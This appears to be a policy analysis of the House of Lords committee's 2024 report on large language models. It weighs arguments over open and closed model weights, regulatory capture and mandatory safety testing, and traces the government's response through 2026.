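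OpenUK, Meta's partner on the Llama 2 launch, said that openness would keep customers from being locked in to a few large suppliers. It also argued that open models carried largely the same risks as closed ones, because bad actors could generally get new technology anyway, as the LLaMA leak had shown. The leak is a poor example, since the developer of a closed model does not send its weights to outsiders. OpenUK was more persuasive when it warned that a company releasing a model with commercial restrictions might gain long-term control over the businesses that built on it, a warning that applied to Meta.

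The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the most hostile to regulation. The House of Lords (2024) report quotes its warning that large AI companies must not be allowed to set up a "government-protected cartel" because of speculative risks. The firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models* also described open source as an "unbounded laboratory" for academics, free from commercial licences. The firm stood to gain from light rules. Its US policy submission, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), describes it as a leading investor in open-source AI developers, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

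Google and Microsoft said they supported open technology in general but thought that powerful, openly available language models needed more safeguards. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that existing laws already covered many misuses of AI, but that AI might let bad actors do these things on a much larger scale. He added that open release would make it harder to protect authors and artists. Google used closed models in its products and sold access to them, so free alternatives threatened its income, as they did Microsoft's. Getty Images, which licenses photographs and was suing Stability AI over its training data, also opposed any gap in the rules for open models.

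These interests overlapped. Google had invested in Hugging Face, Microsoft offered Llama 2 to its cloud customers, and Sherman had acknowledged that Meta also had commercial motives. A witness's interest is a reason to check their argument, and much of what the witnesses disagreed about in 2023 can now be checked.

At the time of the inquiry, open models trailed the best closed ones on broad tests of ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that they were about a year behind. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. In December 2026 the strongest open models are Chinese and still some months behind the best closed models on sale. The leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. The short lag between open models and the closed ones on sale supports Brooks's claim that open models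 would give customers a real alternative. It also means anyone may be able to download a model with the same dangerous ability as a closed one within a year, so the off switch mainly gives defenders time to prepare.

American companies have taken up that alternative, which creates a new problem for their government. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The companies' choices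 support what Sherman and Brooks said about access and cost, but give less support to the argument Meta made to an American agency in 2024, that open release would lead the world to build on American technology.

The evidence of misuse has grown too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said this broke its acceptable use policy, but it could not take the model back. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 1,286 illegal AI-made videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. Its analysts saw signs that offenders were fine-tuning freely available models, as Hogarth had described. These models generate video and are not language models, but their misuse shows how determined users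 can turn published weights to a purpose that almost everyone condemns.

The clearest recent warning about language models concerns cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. Google and Microsoft were therefore right that criminals would use open models, but keeping a model's weights private does not keep criminals out if they can buy someone else's access. The Centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not new in kind, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of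 those it had seen.

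## What the committee concluded on open models and regulatory capture

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported in February 2024, before most of the evidence on misuse appeared. It therefore had to judge open release largely from forecasts and from witnesses whose arguments, it noted, partly reflected their own interests. It concluded that Britain needed both open and closed models, and warned ministers that either side might secure rules in its own favour.

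### Open and closed models in one market

In chapter 3 the committee reported its witnesses' view that open models were cheaper and easier to build on than closed ones, but less capable and harder to recall. A market with only closed models would also be risky, since one supplier's failure could stop many businesses working at once.

The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, had already concluded that good outcomes would need both open and closed models among the leaders. The committee agreed, partly because few of the UK's roughly 3,170 AI companies, 88 per cent of which were micro or small businesses, were likely to build large language models themselves. Most had more to gain from good terms for building on somebody else's model, and Sherman's argument about access was strongest for these companies.

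The committee's main recommendation was for the government to make market competition an explicit policy objective. Ben Brooks of Stability AI had asked for "open innovation and competition in AI" to have that status, but the committee adopted only competition. It said the objective did not mean favouring open models over closed ones, or the reverse, but that regulation should not "stifle low-risk open access model providers". It also asked ministers to work with the competition regulator to keep the market under close review.

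An explicit objective would require officials drafting a safety rule to consider who could afford to comply, but it would not settle what to do when the safer rule is also the less competitive one. Much of the recommendation's effect depends on the term "low-risk", which the committee did not define, and it is unclear whether the term applies to the provider or the model. A small model that summarises letters would surely qualify, but one that matched the best closed models might not, whoever published it. The recommendation therefore gave Meta no assurance about its future releases.

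### The next generation of open models

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, was comfortable with the open models of 2023 but worried about their successors. At the last hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, Stowell asked him whether the government was open to open source. "We are open to evidence on open source," he replied. He said ministers would be very much in favour of open source if they could "cryogenically freeze AI in its current state". But if models became an order of magnitude more powerful, the danger of their reaching the wrong hands would be much more serious. He agreed that both sides had arguments about safety and innovation, and said the government was "wrestling with" them.

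This was close to Sherman's position. Both men wanted to judge open release by what a model could do, and neither named a result that would rule it out. Sherman left the decision to the developer, while Camrose had not settled who should make it. Judging by capability is sensible, but a judgement can become outdated. After a model's weights are published, people go on fine-tuning them and connecting them to new software, so a model that seems harmless on release may not remain so.

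The committee dealt with this danger in chapter 5, under the heading "Uncontrollable proliferation". It noted that some open models took only six hours and a few hundred dollars to train. It cited a paper on Koala, a chatbot built at the University of California, Berkeley, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA. As with Alpaca, the few hundred dollars did not include the far larger sum Meta had spent on LLaMA itself.

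Besides the problem of recalling released models, the committee found that no central registry recorded where a released version had come from. Many models would be hosted abroad, where British regulators would struggle to oversee them. Keeping a model closed would not fully solve these problems, since hackers, spies or disgruntled employees might steal or leak the weights.

The committee concluded that highly capable open models posed a credible security risk, but that a ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways to identify and track models after release, and to standardise the documentation developers supply. It also wanted the Institute to review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model, a question Sherman wanted developers to answer for themselves.

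Tracking copies of a model would be difficult. A developer can try to build an identifying mark into a model, which might let police work out which model a criminal had used after they seized the computer. They could not use the mark to find other copies, and further fine-tuning might remove it.

### Mandatory tests

In chapter 7 the committee asked for more than Sherman had offered. Leading developers had promised to let the government test their models, but the committee thought it naive to rely on promises for long. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive and taken him back within days, which showed how suddenly the people behind such promises could change. Camrose had also confirmed that no Chinese company had made Britain such a promise.

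The committee therefore recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with developers sharing the results with the government. It wanted the government to have clear powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release, order a recall, or make websites take a model down. Developers would not need a licence, which Larter's plan would have required. For an open model, the power to suspend a release matters most, because a recall would come too late.

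The committee did not explain how these proposals fitted with its view that extensive legislation on language models was premature. A power to stop a company from releasing its product would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament. The committee also left the hardest decision, which models to test, to the Institute. It listed size, computing power, cost and capability as possible criteria, but admitted that none was a perfect predictor of risk. It said the tests must not impose undue barriers, "particularly to open access providers". Every large developer would have an interest in where the threshold fell, and the Institute would need industry's help to set it.

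### How capture could happen

The committee thought regulatory capture might come about through lobbying, through officials lacking technical knowledge and relying on a narrow pool of private-sector experts, or through groupthink, in which people who share an outlook stop questioning it. Capture can happen without bribery or even bad intentions, and one result could be rules that keep new competitors out.

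Suppose officials need a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and the only people who have built one work for two leading developers. Those developers sincerely recommend their own method, which requires twenty specialists and a secure laboratory. No one consulted objects, because they can all afford it. The resulting rule may make the public safer, but it also shuts out start-ups that cannot pay for the test.

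The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". Its best evidence is in chapter 7, which reports what ten regulators said about their staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists and no specialists in AI governance. The medicines regulator had the equivalent of one and a half governance specialists. But Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts.

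The evidence in chapter 3 itself was thinner. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that large companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". The committee also cited press reports that technology companies were funding the salaries of AI policy staff in the US Congress. None of this identifies a British rule that a company had captured, but Britain had hardly any rules specific to AI at the time, so the committee could only warn of the risk.

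In paragraph 49 it recommended stronger safeguards in the regulators and in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They would cover internal policy work, dealings with industry and decisions to commission outside advice. The committee suggested these options:

- Officials could measure how new policies and standards affect competition, for example by estimating how many small firms could pay for a proposed test.
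- They could build red teaming, systematic challenge and outside criticism into policymaking. Red teaming here means giving somebody the job of attacking a proposal before ministers adopt it.
- They could have more technical training, so that they can judge an expert's advice for themselves.
- They could publish proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation, so that people outside the discussions can object.

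Red teaming is the most direct remedy for groupthink. Training would reduce the reliance on industry, though slowly, and officials who gain expertise may leave for better-paid jobs. Consultation offers less protection against lobbying, since the companies with the most at stake can send the longest responses. The committee did not ask for fuller records of lobbying. Elsewhere in its report it called for more secondments from industry, subject to these safeguards. A government short of experts has to find them somewhere, but seconding them from industry makes the safeguards more important.

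The committee discussed conflicts of interest separately, using Ian Hogarth as its example. He had invested extensively in AI companies before he took charge of the Taskforce. The committee commended his commitment to public service, which it acknowledged had cost him money, and said there was no suggestion of a link between his investments and his appointment or later changes in policy. It objected that the government had set no deadline for publicly confirming that the conflicts were resolved, and had revealed too little about how it resolved them. It recommended publishing an outline of the arrangements for handling conflicts in senior AI roles, and a statement within six months of appointment that those arrangements were complete.

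### How Meta figures in the report

Chapter 3 cites neither Meta's written evidence nor Sherman. This is how the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used Meta across the whole report, apart from the list of witnesses:

| Paragraph | What the committee cited | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Written evidence, with five other submissions | The general case for responsible innovation |
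| 9 | LLaMA | An example of a large language model |
| 13 | Sherman | Fine-tuning can improve a model |
| 14 | Make-A-Video and OPT | Examples of closed and open release |
| 43 | A news story about Google DeepMind's chief rejecting Meta's criticisms | Concern about regulatory capture |
| 44 | Meta's backing of the AI Alliance | Growing private influence on policy |
| 61 | Sherman | Language models could be a "force for inclusion", for example by helping people with visual impairments |
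| 118 | The LLaMA leak | People can adapt open models to spread hate |
| 143 | Written evidence, with two other submissions | Open models are improving and spreading faster |
| 144 | A news story about a protest against Meta | Concern about uncontrollable proliferation |
| 146 | The exchange with Sherman on open release, without his name | Outsiders can improve open models quickly |
| 204 | Sherman | Responsibility falls on every level of the chain |
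| 234 | Sherman | Less training data may mean worse or more biased models |
| 243 | Sherman | Copyright cases may take a decade or more |

Sherman's case for open release appears only in paragraph 146, where the committee added that openness also helps malicious users. His remark about the courts had more effect, because the committee used it to argue that ministers could not leave copyright to the judges, a conclusion Meta probably had not hoped for.

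The news story in paragraph 43 is about a dispute outside the inquiry. Just before the Bletchley Park summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on social media of lobbying for regulatory capture. The committee cited the story, along with evidence from four witnesses, as a sign of "mounting concern" about capture. Two of the witnesses, OpenUK and Andreessen Horowitz, had links to Meta. The concern also came from beyond Meta's allies, since the other two witnesses were Lawrence, whose professorship is named after DeepMind, and a technology company called NquiringMinds.

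Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, three weeks after Sherman's hearing. The committee listed it alongside the Frontier Model Forum, led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that open and closed developers were each "seeking a beneficial regulatory framework". Meta also joined the Forum in May 2024.

The committee's warning about regulatory capture helps Meta's case, because a costly licence designed with advice from the leading closed developers is a good example of what the committee feared. But such a licence would mostly hurt start-ups, since Sherman had accepted that a company of Meta's size could cope. The warning also applies to Meta, which could benefit from a different kind of capture if lawmakers gave lighter duties to any model that its developer called open. OpenUK had seen that risk in the EU's AI Act. The committee's refusal to favour open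 models would help to prevent this kind of capture.

### What ministers did with the recommendations

Donelan (2024) sent the government's response on 17 April. She agreed that open-source AI would be important for competition and innovation, but said ministers had to balance this against the risks of releasing the most powerful models. She said any rules for highly capable models would be "nuanced, targeted" and would do as little harm as possible to valuable open-source work. She accepted that developers of the most powerful systems might need binding requirements, but would not rush to legislate. Her three-paragraph answer to chapter 3 said that everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, but mentioned none of the safeguards in paragraph 49.

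Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May, welcoming the government's work with open-source developers and asking again for an explicit competition objective. She was disappointed that ministers had made no public commitment on regulatory capture, and said this had to "go beyond declaring interests". She warned that even an unfounded perception that policymakers and technology leaders were too close could do lasting damage to public trust.

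Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that competition in digital markets was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. That plan dated from 2021 and covered digital markets in general, so she offered nothing new for AI. She promised to promote open source "where it is safe to do so" and said the government was consulting OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. The government had also hired its own researchers and engineers, with experience at leading AI companies. This reduces officials' dependence on lobbyists for technical knowledge, but it may do little about groupthink if the recruits share their former employers' assumptions.

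Six days later the prime minister called an election, which Labour won. Hansard records that in the Lords debate on 21 November 2024, Stowell urged the new government to avoid policies that would limit open-source development, and to apply safety tests only to the largest and riskiest models. She disliked the technology secretary's suggestion that ministers should treat technology companies like nation states. But she was pleased that the department had published the conflicts of interest of key senior figures, which was close to what the committee had recommended.

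Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised binding requirements for the "handful" of companies developing the most advanced models, and a statutory basis for the Institute. That was roughly the narrow scope Stowell wanted. But on mandatory testing, he said the existing voluntary approach was the correct one. On competition, he pointed to a new Act that gave the competition regulator more powers over digital markets. His reply in Hansard did not address open models or regulatory capture.

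Ministers had still not introduced the promised AI bill by the end of 2025. The Institute, which they renamed the AI Security Institute that February, went on testing models by agreement with their developers. Some of its researchers helped write *Deep Ignorance*, the study of removing dangerous biology from training data, so it was at least working on the safety of published weights. But no British law yet dealt specifically with publishing a language model's weights. The closest proposal was in the Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025, which would make it an offence to possess or supply an AI model made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. It was aimed at the people who make and share such models, not at the developers of the general-purpose models they alter.

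The new competition powers took effect in January 2025. In October the regulator used them to bring Google's search business, including its AI summaries, under closer control, but left out Google's Gemini assistant. This may help publishers and rival search engines, but it does little for a small firm choosing a language model. In January ministers had replaced the regulator's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, because they wanted the regulator to do more for economic growth. The appointment raises the problem of perception that Stowell had described, though it does not prove capture, and Gurr may understand large technology companies better than most regulators do.

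Meta also played a small part in building the government's expertise. In July 2025 ministers announced a scheme to place AI specialists in government for a year to build open-source tools. Meta funded it with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. The scheme would give officials some of the technical help they lacked, and tools that no supplier could withdraw. It would also give them a reason to think well of Meta and of open release. The committee's proposals would have given someone in the department the job of arguing against the scheme before ministers agreed to it.
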